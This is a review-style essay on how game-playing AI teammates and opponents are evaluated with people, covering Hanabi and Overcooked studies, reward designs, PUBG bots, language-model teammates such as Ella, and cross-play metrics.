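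A bot with fixed rules was at a distance of 3.001 from the human players. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning, without human data, were much closer. Both divide the task among several networks. The agent with two layers of networks was at a distance of 0.635, and the one with three layers was at 0.915.

After each game, participants rated how human-like their opponent's play was on a seven-point scale. These ratings did not differ significantly between the three opponents, so the thesis concludes that a more human-like style does not necessarily make an agent more believable. However, players rated the two-layer agent as fairer than the rule-based bot (5.4 against 4.1) and more predictable than the three-layer agent (4.7 against 3.6). Van Ham suggests that perceived intelligence and fairness matter more to players than overall style.

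That may be true, but the evidence comes from a small sample, the same weakness as in a Turing test with few judges. Only 27 people finished all three games, and each of them met only one type of opponent, so a moderate difference in believability could easily have gone unnoticed.

The style numbers also leave out a lot. Because they add up to 1, a player who does a little of everything gets the same result as one who does a great deal of everything. The distance compares averages, so an agent that played in exactly the average human style in every game would score a perfect 0, although people differ from one another. The style numbers don't show how often players attack when they can, which the thesis measures separately. People and the two-layer agent both used 78% of their chances to attack an enemy unit, while the rule-based bot used 91% because its rules made it attack whenever it could.

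Experts can notice things that nobody thought to count. In one case, three strong Diplomacy players picked the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Checklists make expert ratings more systematic but harder to use. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* mentions a checklist for shooters that covers 48 cognitive skills on ten levels. Judges at the 2010 BotPrize found it appropriate but could not keep all its details in mind while judging.

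### Watching or playing

A judge who only watches a video can't interact with the agent to test a guess about it. Milani and colleagues let their judges pause and replay the videos, but a judge in the game could have blocked the agent's path to see what it would do. This limitation matters most when judging teammates. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents' fixed delivery route might look normal in a short video with a partner who kept clear, but a person standing in the way would soon notice it.

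In 2026, the revived BotPrize used a new shooter and had some judges vote while playing and others vote on anonymous videos. The final score is the average of the two groups' scores, and the results are in BotPrize's *Unity FPS · Human-Like AI Challenge*.

| Player | Type | Judged human during play | Judged human on video | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | Human | 100% | 77% | 88% |
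| Player1 | Human | 100% | 44% | 72% |
| PepeBot | Bot | 50% | 35% | 42% |
| ADANN | Bot | 7% | 21% | 14% |

Everyone who judged during play recognised both people, but fewer than half of those who watched the videos recognised Player1. PepeBot was 50 points behind Player1 in play and only nine points behind on video. Two people and two bots are too few to show that this happens generally, and the scores are a poor measure of progress since 2012 because the game, the rules and the judges have all changed. But the judging method clearly made a large difference to the same four players' scores, and averaging the two scores hides that difference.

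When judges play the game themselves, judging distracts them from playing. Milani and colleagues cite earlier work in which some players concentrated on the game and others on the verdict, which made the results unreliable. To avoid this, *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* proposes counting the reports that many online games already let players make about suspected bots. This leaves the game unchanged, and it assumes that less convincing bots will get more reports. The paper calls the results of its first trial "extremely encouraging". However, players may mostly report bots when they lose or suspect cheating, so a clumsy bot that nobody minds could get fewer reports than a very good human player.

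## Can an agent be trained for the player's experience as well as for winning?

Researchers have trained agents to help players reach their own goals, such as a high personal score. Players preferred these agents, even though teams with them won slightly less often. In an experiment with Hanabi, some people scored well with a partner they disliked, which is a reason to try training agents for the player's experience as well as for winning.

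### Good scores with a disliked partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play the card game with two agents. The Other-Play agent was trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with strangers, while SmartBot followed hand-written rules. After a practice game, everyone played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants rated 12 statements after every game and compared the agents at the end.

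The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), yet participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, and considered it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. Of the eight direct comparisons, only the one about mental workload showed no clear difference. Comments suggested that some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it, so a low workload isn't always a good sign. One player said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

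With only 29 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners. Some individual results are more informative. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The participant with the highest total score also preferred SmartBot.

| Participant | Average with Other-Play | Average with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (4 = neutral, 7 = strongest) |
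|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.0 | 9.3 | 7 |
| 19 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 7 |
| 20 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 6 |

For comparison, pairs of people on the website Hanab.live score 17 on average, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Scores in the study tended to rise with practice, but three of these four people played with the Other-Play agent first, so practice can't explain why they did better with it.

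MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* overstates the result when it says that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent. The ten less experienced players rated the two agents about equally after their games, while the 19 experienced players were much harsher on the Other-Play agent. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose actions they can't interpret.

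### Which moves cost an agent its partner's trust?

The same group later tested eight agents with 241 people for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each participant played with two of the agents, and the researchers added up six of the participant's answers about each one to get a teamwork rating. When they left out an agent that played at random, the correlation between the team's score and this rating was only 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

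Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Among the agent moves they flagged, 43% of the plays had already been ruled out by the available hints, and 13% of the discards were of cards known to be playable. In games between agents, again excluding the random agent, such blunders made up about 1% of moves or less.

The paper estimates that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often is associated with a rating nine points lower on a 35-point scale. But the rate of such discards ranged only from 0 to 0.5% among the seven non-random agents, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. With so few agents, any trait that happens to separate popular agents from unpopular ones will correlate with the ratings. The button presses are better evidence because they refer to particular moves.

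People evidently don't dislike partners just because they were trained by reinforcement learning, since some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by one form of it, off-belief learning. The basic version learns to take hints at face value, without private conventions, and each later version assumes that its partner plays like the previous one.

The Other-Play agent and SmartBot received comparable ratings this time. The paper says this largely supports the earlier result, but the 2021 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The ranking of the two agents is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a weak connection between score and satisfaction.

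### Rewarding an agent for the help it adds

In Honor of Kings, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. A high MVP score, which rates individual performance, got more votes than winning. Players also wanted to participate more, have more highlights and collect more resources.

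The obvious approach is to add these goals to the agent's objective:

J = V + αV_H

where V is the agent's expected return from the game, V_H is the player's expected return from personal goals, and α is a weight. But good players achieve much of this alone, so the agent also collects reward when it has done nothing to help. An agent trained this way followed a simulated player around for the whole match, and its win rate dropped sharply.

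Gao and colleagues therefore first estimate what the player would achieve with an ordinary teammate. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages. In the first, an agent trained only to win plays alongside a model of a human player, with both held fixed. A network learns from these games to predict V₀(s), the player's return from personal goals in each situation s.

In the second stage, V₀ stays fixed and the agent trains further. The gain from its action a is

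Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V₀(s)

where G_H is the player's return from personal goals. Another network estimates the average gain of the actions that help, Δ̄(s). The training signal for an action is then

A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − Δ̄(s)]

where A(s, a) is how much better the action is for winning than the agent's average choice in that situation. Half of the training games contain only agents, to preserve their skill at winning.

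Suppose a player would earn 5 points towards personal goals with an ordinary teammate, and helpful actions add 2 on average. If the agent protects the player, who then earns 8, the gain is 3 and the bracket is 3 − 2 = +1. If the agent only follows the player, who then earns 5, the gain is 0 and the bracket is 0 − 2 = −2.

V₀(s) and Δ̄(s) depend on the situation but not on the agent's action, so subtracting them doesn't change the expected policy gradient, the average direction in which training moves the policy. In theory, the method therefore has the same objective as adding the two returns, so its better results presumably come from how training behaves in practice, for example from less noise or from limits on the size of each update.

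The same 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates. The players did not know which type of agent they had.

| Result | Top 1%, ordinary agent | Top 1%, gain-trained agent | Top 30%, ordinary agent | Top 30%, gain-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
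| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

On all four personal measures, the weaker players did better with the gain-trained agent than the top players did with the ordinary one. Players also gave the gain-trained agent higher ratings for gaming experience and overall preference. One player said it "frequently helps me do what I want to do".

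Either drop in win rate could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches per agent in each group, which would give each difference a standard error of more than five percentage points. However, the win rate also fell slightly in 10,000 simulated games, so the decrease is probably real.

Every team in these tests had only one person, so the tests don't show how the agent would handle human teammates who want the same thing. In one match, the ordinary agent competed with the player for a monster that yields resources, while the gain-trained agent left it to the player. Two human teammates could not both have had it. The method also gives every player the same four goals, so someone who cares only about winning would be worse off. Gao and colleagues partly address this with a switch that makes the agent help with personal goals only when the team's chances of winning are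 above a chosen threshold.

### Using people's judgements as the reward

Whether an agent has put a cup "near" someone can't be measured with a simple count, as resources in Honor of Kings can. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) had people judge whether an agent succeeded at such tasks. In a simulated 3D house, a person gave instructions or asked questions, and the agent tried to follow or answer them. The agent had first learned by behaviour cloning from games between two people.

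Raters then watched recordings and marked moments of progress or regression. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, they marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as regression. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

Two recordings with different tasks are hard to compare, so the reward model compares two moments in the same recording. It gives each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything up to that point. The probability that a later moment t′ is better is

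P(t′ better than t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(t′) − U(t)]))

If the raters made only positive marks between the two moments, training raises this probability, and if they made only negative marks, training lowers it. A difference in utility of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object, as long as the utility returns to the same value each time.

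Training with people in real time would have been difficult, so the software replayed recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. This limits what the agent can learn about conversation, because a recording can't answer the agent's questions.

In live tests, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, significantly more than for the cloned agent. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of human performance, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. Another agent, trained with hard-coded rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but badly on requests people made up themselves.

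The researchers also repeated the whole cycle for tower building. They collected new recordings with the improved agent, had people mark them, updated the reward model and trained the agent again. After two rounds, the agent scored higher than people at it.

The raters judged progress towards a goal, though, not whether the agent was pleasant. An agent could bring the right cup and still irritate the player. The same procedure could use marks for irritation, but the player would have to make them, since someone watching a recording can only guess how the player felt.

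The team also warns that raters may favour immediate progress, which would make the agent less likely to take a step that looks bad but pays off later. For Hanabi, Siu and colleagues suggest training the agent not to make moves that look like mistakes, or explaining those moves to the player beforehand. Removing them could make an agent more popular but weaker.

### Why consider the other player's interests?

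Shapira and Azaria (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, give a selfish reason for an agent to consider the other player. They study situations in which the two players' interests partly conflict and there is little data on how people behave. Azaria (2022), in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, writes the agent's objective as

βu(A) + (1 − β)u(H)

where u(A) is the agent's utility, u(H) is the person's, and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the agent considers only itself.

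A human model built from little data is likely to be wrong, and people tend to depart from its predictions when doing so benefits them. An agent can partly account for this by giving weight to the person's utility. Suppose it can choose a fair plan, worth 7 to each player, or a selfish one. If the person goes along with the selfish plan, the agent gets 10 and the person gets 1. If the person resists, the agent gets 2 and the person gets 6.

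Suppose a poor human model predicts that 90% of people will go along with the selfish plan. The plan then appears to be worth 9.2 to the agent, so an agent with β = 1 chooses it. But resisting is better for the person, and if only 20% actually go along, the plan is worth 3.6 to the agent. With β = 0.5, the selfish plan's estimated value is 0.5 × 9.2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.35, so the agent chooses the fair plan and gets 7.

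Shapira and Azaria provide a formula for setting the balance and report results from two domains. Their agent earned significantly more for itself than agents that ignored the person's utility.

Azaria argues that an agent can be more selfish when its human model is more accurate, so this reason to consider the player weakens as data accumulate. A designer who values the player's experience for its own sake would keep β below 1 even with a perfect model. In a common-payoff game, the weighting makes no difference if the person cares only about the shared reward. The Honor of Kings players also cared about other things, so their interests could differ from the team's.

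An agent also has to learn the person's utility. Azaria notes that people may not fully know their own goals, or may misreport them to get a better deal. He suggests asking people why they took particular actions.

### Letting players set their partner's habits

A player could also tell the agent directly how to behave. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained Overcooked partners with the usual reward plus adjustable ones for putting onions in pots, plating soup and delivering it. These adjustable rewards can make an agent seek out or avoid a task, like the hidden rewards that Yu and colleagues gave their simulated partners. The settings change at random between training episodes, and the policy receives them as input, so a single network learns many styles and a player can later choose one.

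The first study, with 59 people, kept the settings neutral and hidden. In four of the five standard kitchens, teams with the new partner delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, and people usually preferred the new partner.

In a second study, 116 people played with three versions of the new partner. They could set one version to encourage, discourage or ignore two behaviours, filling pots and serving soup (which combined plating and delivery). Another had settings they could see but not change, and the third had hidden settings. Each person played three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, then chose a partner for a final round.

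The controllable partner was the most popular choice in every kitchen. The table shows how much higher people rated the two versions with visible settings than the version with hidden settings. Ratings were on a 21-step scale, and the differences are adjusted for the score.

| Rating | Visible but fixed settings | Controllable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
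| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable but hardly more enjoyable. Being able to choose them raised enjoyment about as much as delivering one more dish did. People also expected more of the partner when they had chosen the settings, because their ratings of enjoyment and effectiveness then depended more on whether it followed them.

In three kitchens, people most often encouraged one behaviour and discouraged the other, although other settings led to equal or better scores. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for predictability. People may instead have wanted a clear division of labour, or to keep a job for themselves because they enjoyed it.

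### Human-like or merely predictable?

The best evidence that a partner need not play like a person comes from the off-belief agents, which people rated among the best teammates even though the agents learned without recordings of people. Many of the moves that annoyed participants were plain blunders, such as playing a card that could not be right. An agent can avoid these by playing consistently and sensibly, without copying human habits.

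SmartBot is a harder case because its rules use common human conventions. Its popularity in 2021 could mean that people like familiar play, or that they like play they can follow. Experienced players have learned to expect other people's habits, so for them familiar play is largely the same as play they can follow.

Predictability alone doesn't seem to be enough, judging by the Overcooked partner with visible but fixed settings. In Hanabi, agents that used a more varied mix of actions tended to get higher teamwork ratings (r = 0.30, again excluding the random agent). Siu and colleagues suggest that the right amount of variety depends on the task, and that people in manufacturing, for example, might want a very repetitive partner.

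Azaria considers the extreme case of an agent that never adapts and leaves people to adjust to it, just as they have learned to keep off railway tracks because trains can't stop suddenly. He rejects this approach for self-driving cars, where a person's mistake could be fatal. In a game, the only risk is that the player gets bored or annoyed.

A comparison with agents that imitate people is missing. Siu and colleagues wanted to include two Hanabi agents built from human games, but the agents' developers had not released the models. Overcooked players slightly preferred Fictitious Co-Play to an agent trained to play with a human clone, but that comparison did not include the clone itself.

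*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses a more suitable design. In one of its three studies, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with an agent trained by playing with the rule-based one. The paper develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, which would make ratings from different experiments easier to compare.

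The evidence so far suggests that players want a teammate whose actions they can understand and who gives them some say in how to play. Playing like a human is one way for an agent to be understandable, but it can also lead the agent to make human mistakes. Players may want opponents to be less predictable, because a player who can predict an opponent's every move has little reason to keep playing.

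## What has happened when AI teammates and opponents met the public?

Far more people have played with or against AI in commercial games than any laboratory could recruit. Several of these AI players use hand-written rules or language models instead of reinforcement learning, and much of the evidence about them comes from their makers. The most detailed academic study is of opponents that a company designed to be easy to beat.

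### Bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

In PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooter released in 2017, dozens of players fight on one map to be the last one alive. Beginners kept losing to experienced players and giving up, so in 2020 the developers began adding bots to some matches. Players knew bots were present but usually couldn't tell during a match which opponents were bots, though the match records showed this afterwards. Anyone who wanted only human opponents could choose a different mode.

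*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, follows 3,798 people who played on PCs between December 2019 and August 2020. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that playing time rose by 49.3% and time with friends by 27.7%, which University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (July 2026) rounds to about 50% and 28%. The number of games rose less, by 16.7% overall and by 8.8% for games with friends.

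It is unclear how the developers built the bots. The *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* says they can learn, but cites only a gaming news article for this, so the bots are not evidence for or against reinforcement learning. Their weakness is better documented. The University of Florida describes them as just a little worse than the average person, but by the average distance from which they eliminated opponents, they were worse than 92.5% of the people in the sample.

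### Did the bots cause the extra play?

Playing time might have risen in 2020 anyway, not least because of the pandemic. The researchers therefore compared people who played only matches with bots from their first such match onwards with people who played only matches without bots. Suppose weekly play rises from 10 to 16 minutes in the first group and from 10 to 12 in the second. The estimated effect is then 6 − 2 = 4 minutes. This is called a difference-in-differences design, and the regression is essentially

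log(yᵢₜ) = βBᵢₜ + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is, for example, the playing time of person i in week t. Bᵢₜ is 1 from the person's first match with bots onwards and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of the bots. Xᵢₜ stands for other influences, such as the difficulty of the matches. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between people, δₜ absorbs anything that affects everyone in the same week, and εᵢₜ is the error.

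The design works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the bots. In the eight weeks before people first met bots, the share of games they played with friends stayed within about one percentage point of the expected level. The results were similar when the researchers compared people with similar playing histories.

They also tested other explanations. Waiting times didn't change significantly. Matches became about 21% shorter, which could explain why people played more of them but not why they spent more time playing overall. The check on the pandemic is weaker, because leaving out everyone who had started playing after 1 March 2020 removed only about 1% of the sample, and the remaining players could also have had more free time.

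A more serious problem is that people can meet a bot only in a week when they play. Someone who feels like playing more is therefore more likely to end up in the group that met bots, and that temporary interest could also explain the extra play. The share of games with friends jumped by about 33 percentage points in the week of the first match with bots, then stayed 8 to 11 points above the earlier level for the next eight weeks. Part of the first jump must be automatic, because everyone played that week and many had not played in the weeks before.

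The researchers found that nothing in people's playing history consistently predicted whether or when they would meet bots. They calculated that the effect on playing time would remain significant unless some hidden factor changed a person's odds of meeting bots by a factor of more than 1.7. Renewed interest in the game might well be such a factor. The bots probably increased play, but the design can't establish by how much.

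The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because they can depend on the unit of time. Most of the sample played rarely, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers commonly add 1 before taking the logarithm. Going from 0 to 2 minutes of play then raises the logarithm by 1.1 if time is measured in minutes, but by 4.8 if it is measured in seconds. The appendices acknowledge this problem and give estimates from other models.

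| Weekly outcome | Headline increase | Increase in a Poisson model | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 16.7% | 78.1% | 0.25 games |
| Playing time | 49.3% | Not given | 2.5 minutes |
| Games with friends | 8.8% | 82.9% | 0.13 games |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | Not given | 1.5 minutes |

On average, people played about one extra game a month. That is a large increase for people who had been playing about three minutes a week, but someone who reads only a headline about 50% more playing time may imagine hours of extra play.

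The researchers' explanation is that easy wins gave people confidence. They measured confidence by the distance from which people eliminated opponents, and responsibility towards the team by the number of assists. Both measure performance, so they can't show what people believed about themselves. Interviews with ten players support the explanation more directly, since some of the players said bots helped them recover from a bad run.

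Some experienced players objected to the bots. In TechRadar's *PUBG is dying*, a member of a squad with over 3,000 hours on the Xbox version describes meeting no human opponents until the end of each match. The squad downloaded a rival game that night. Gamepressure's *PUBG Players Outraged by Introduction of Bots* reports accusations that the company was hiding a fall in player numbers. The study found more play at every skill level, with a stronger effect among novices. However, an average increase doesn't rule out the loss of some dedicated players, and the study didn't cover consoles.

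### A racing agent trained by reinforcement learning

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the PlayStation racing series Gran Turismo, learned to race through reinforcement learning. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars.

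Sophy was penalized for collisions because racing's rules of sportsmanship are hard to state exactly. An agent penalized heavily for any contact can protect itself by always giving way, while one penalized too lightly can gain by pushing rivals off the road. Sophy lost a team race to four of the world's best drivers in July 2021 and won the rematch in October.

Most people would not enjoy playing against an opponent that beats champions. When Sony brought Sophy to Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, the main mode offered several levels of difficulty and gave the agents cars of differing performance, so a person could win without the agents making artificial mistakes. A separate one-on-one race with identical cars let people race Sophy at full strength.

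This kind of adjustment matters because better opponents can lead people to play less. In one multiplayer racing game, people who faced AI-powered opponents instead of rule-based ones later played less and performed worse. The races were more immersive but also more competitive, and the competition discouraged them. Highly skilled players coped better.

### PUBG Ally

Unlike a bot that loses on purpose, an AI teammate has to know what the player wants. PUBG Ally, made by the game's publisher, Krafton, lets players tell it aloud. It was in public beta from 17 to 30 June 2026 under the name Ella. Krafton's developers explain how it works in an interview published by NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology.

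Speech recognition first turns the player's words into text. A language model with 2 billion parameters then decides what to do. It can request text descriptions, drawn from the game's data, of Ella's condition, the teammate, nearby items or any fighting. Its reply goes to a speech generator, and its instructions go to a behaviour tree, a set of rules for choosing actions in the game. A game event can also start this process, so Ella can speak or act without a request from the player.

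The behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions by itself. If an enemy appears at close range, Ella can shoot at once, but a request to look for a particular weapon part goes through the language model. Much of the engineering effort went into deciding which tasks each system should handle. DPMT, an experimental Overcooked partner, divided its work similarly, but between a large and a small language model.

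Krafton tried larger models on remote servers, but the replies were often too slow for a firefight. The small model is compressed and runs on the player's computer, on graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. To make up for its limited knowledge, the developers restricted Ella to one map and one mode. They gave a larger model a precise description of the map, the items and Ella's abilities, then trained the small model to imitate the larger model's responses, a technique called distillation. The interview doesn't describe any reinforcement learning.

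The small model also learned from the larger one to recheck the game state instead of relying on earlier answers. Krafton says Ella's factual statements can therefore be traced to data it has just retrieved.

A reviewer for PCGamesN had a different experience. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away but, when asked to shoot, replied that there were no enemies in sight. It also said a supply crate was gone when it was still there. An enemy then shot the reviewer in full view of Ella, which remarked, "You're down." Accurate game data evidently didn't guarantee accurate or useful statements. The agent's view of the match may have been too narrow, so it assumed that anything missing from its data wasn't there.

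The reviewer also complained that Ella would not talk about anything outside the game. This was probably because of the restrictions that made a small model workable, but for this player, chatting about football was part of having a teammate. The review describes one person's session, and the reviewer was also suspicious of Krafton's investment in a defence company, so it doesn't show how most people felt. Krafton says players in its tests "consistently valued" Ella's responsiveness and sense of presence, but it gives no figures or comparison with an ordinary bot. Krafton's research lead is due to discuss the live deployment in a talk called *From NPCs to Teammates* at the AI and Games Conference on 10 November 2026.

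### Ubisoft's Teammates and the awkward pause

Ubisoft's Teammates is a prototype shooter in which virtual soldiers follow spoken orders, such as an order to hide behind a car and wait for a signal. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) reports how the game's developers described the system at an NVIDIA conference. General-purpose language models receive a description of the situation, and their output drives a behaviour tree, so this system too relies on prompts and rules rather than training with human partners.

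At first, a soldier took more than three seconds to respond. One engineer said that even the correct action doesn't seem intelligent after such a wait. The team set a limit of two seconds and got the response time down to 1.5, partly by using faster models and cutting the prompts by 30% from over 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

They also stopped waiting for the model to finish. If the model takes one second to write five instructions of equal length, the first is ready after 0.2 seconds, and the soldier can start running while it writes the rest. The soldier's speech also reaches the player in pieces. This shortens the wait the player notices, though a soldier who starts running before the plan is complete may have to turn back.

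The team also ran a 4-billion-parameter model on the player's computer, using two of the most expensive consumer graphics cards. Ella's smaller model needs much less powerful hardware. Ubisoft's own figures for Teammates measure speed. They don't show whether people play better or have more fun with these soldiers than with ordinary bots that obey a few fixed commands.

### Should players be told that an opponent is a machine?

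Ella and Ubisoft's soldiers are openly artificial, so the question of disclosure mainly concerns opponents, and companies have handled it differently. Birch observed in *PUBG Mobile Uses Bots to Make You Think You’re Better* that the mobile game never explicitly said it used bots. The PC version disclosed that bots were present but not which opponents were bots. When players of the shooter Marvel Rivals suspected bots in ordinary matches, a reader of Push Square (2024) asked for bots to be labelled and objected to usernames that looked real.

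The main argument against labeling AI players is that labels may make the game less enjoyable. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined 25 comparisons from nine studies of people who faced human or computer opponents. Motivation and emotional response were higher with human opponents by 0.63 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). For motivation alone, the difference was 0.44. Sony Interactive Entertainment supported the work.

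Ito attributes the difference to the mere belief that the opponent is a computer. But 14 of the 25 comparisons come from two experiments in which people faced a human in one condition and a computer in the other, so the opponents may also have played differently. Six of the other studies misled participants about their opponent, which better isolates the effect of belief. Their results range from no difference to 1.1 standard deviations. Labeling an opponent as a computer probably reduces enjoyment, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

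Yang of George Mason University also suggests that a win may feel less valuable if the opponent is obviously artificial. That is a reason to make bots convincing, but an awkward argument for keeping them secret, because some of the player's new confidence then depends on mistaking bots for people. A beginner who eliminates ten opponents, seven of them bots, may wrongly think she is ready for a match against people.

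Secrecy about bots can also devalue victories over people, because players can't be sure their opponents were human. The TechRadar squad were unsure whether their last opponents were human and no longer cared much about winning. *When AI Deceives* (Yang, 2026), a study of role-playing games, separates how much deception designers intend from how much players perceive. A company that relies on players not noticing the deception has to keep it hidden for as long as they play.

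The PC version of PUBG suggests a reasonable compromise in which the game tells players before a match that it contains bots, identifies the bots afterwards, and offers a mode without them. Players can then choose the kind of match they want and judge their results accurately, without labels interrupting the match. Some of the interviewed players liked bot matches because they expected less pressure, so knowing about the bots didn't ruin the game for them.

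The increase in play occurred with this partial disclosure, so it is no reason for companies to hide the presence of bots altogether. The study also doesn't show that labelling bots during a match would do harm, because its players faced either unlabelled bots or no bots. A company could test this by visibly labelling the same bots for a random half of its players and comparing how long the two groups keep playing.

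## Do agents that pass tests with simulated partners also work with new people and in new tasks?

Simulated tests are good for identifying agents that can play only with copies of themselves. They are much less reliable for choosing which of several reasonable agents will work best with people. They also show little about how agents will handle new tasks, because most Overcooked agents train and play in a single kitchen. A new kitchen can make a memorised route useless even with a familiar partner, whereas a new person may walk, wait or divide the work in ways that no training partner did.

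### What a cross-play score measures

Most cross-play tests pair agents that the same method produced in separate training runs. With n such agents, the score is

XP = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ J(πᵢ, πⱼ), for all i ≠ j

where J is the team's expected return. A low score means that each agent depends on habits the others did not learn. A high score is harder to interpret because, as Jha and colleagues point out, every run may have settled on the same habit, such as always walking clockwise.

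Suppose two methods both produce agents that can walk only one way around the Coordination Ring kitchen. Method A's agents all walk clockwise, while method B's are evenly split between the two directions. In cross-play, A's agents always match their partner's direction, and B's match it half the time. If people are also evenly split and don't adapt, agents from either method match half of them. A therefore looks twice as good in cross-play, even though both methods' agents are equally bad partners for people. Pairing agents from different methods, as Jha and colleagues also did, makes the partners less likely to share a habit.

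Some papers also report the gap between an agent's score with its own copy and its score in cross-play. A small gap can mean that the agent plays equally badly with everyone. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that agents trained with a maximum-entropy population (MEP) scored 87 points with their own copies and 83 in cross-play. The paper's own agents scored 246 and 168, so their gap was much larger (78 points compared with 4), but they were clearly better with unfamiliar partners.

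Cross-play scores are also hard to compare between studies. In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play agents scored about 200 with their own copies in both the state-blocking paper and the tests by Gessler and colleagues. In cross-play, they scored 138 in the tests by Gessler and colleagues but only 10 in the state-blocking paper. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that versions of Overcooked differ vastly in difficulty. It also mentions the rule that makes a stuck player act at random, which can get a team out of a deadlock the agent would never have resolved by itself.

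A clone of human players resembles a real partner more closely than another agent does, but it can't learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the clone's inability to learn was why their 2019 agent had a smaller advantage with people than with the clone.

### The rival that always circled the same way

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning), a method that concentrates on difficult partners. COLE builds a population one agent at a time. At each stage, it measures how well the existing agents play together, then trains the next agent mostly with those that the others cooperate with badly. In the version that the researchers tested with people, a quarter of the training games were self-play and the rest were with partners from the population, with the difficult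 ones chosen more often.

COLE outscored self-play, population-based training, Fictitious Co-Play and MEP in all five standard kitchens when playing with a cloned human player. Each of the five agents also played with the other four. In Coordination Ring, COLE had the highest average in this second test (166) and MEP the lowest (125).

They then recruited 148 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and discarded 18 questionnaires for problems such as incomplete answers or zero points for everything. Of the remaining 130 participants, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven called themselves experts. Participants received 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they reached a target score.

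After a practice game, each participant played two one-minute games in each of five kitchens, one with COLE and one with a randomly assigned rival. Each rival therefore had only about 32 human partners. The order of the two agents varied, but the kitchens always came in the same order. Participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of the chef's hat.

COLE had the highest scores and ratings in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, every agent except the self-play one did about equally well. In Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better than COLE, although MEP had done worst there when paired with other agents.

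Li and colleagues looked at the recorded games to find out why. MEP always went round the ring anticlockwise, so people could quickly predict its path and plan their own around it. COLE chose its route according to the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts. The other agents evidently could not adjust to MEP's fixed route as people did.

The paper says that MEP's predictability led to "misconceptions" in the ratings, because people credited the agent with more understanding and teamwork than it had. That seems unfair to the participants, who rated how well they understood the agent's intentions. An agent that always takes the same route is easy to understand, and their teams also scored slightly more with it. But a fixed route doesn't always help. In the 2019 study, self-play agents that expected traffic to go one way kept colliding with people in the same kitchen.

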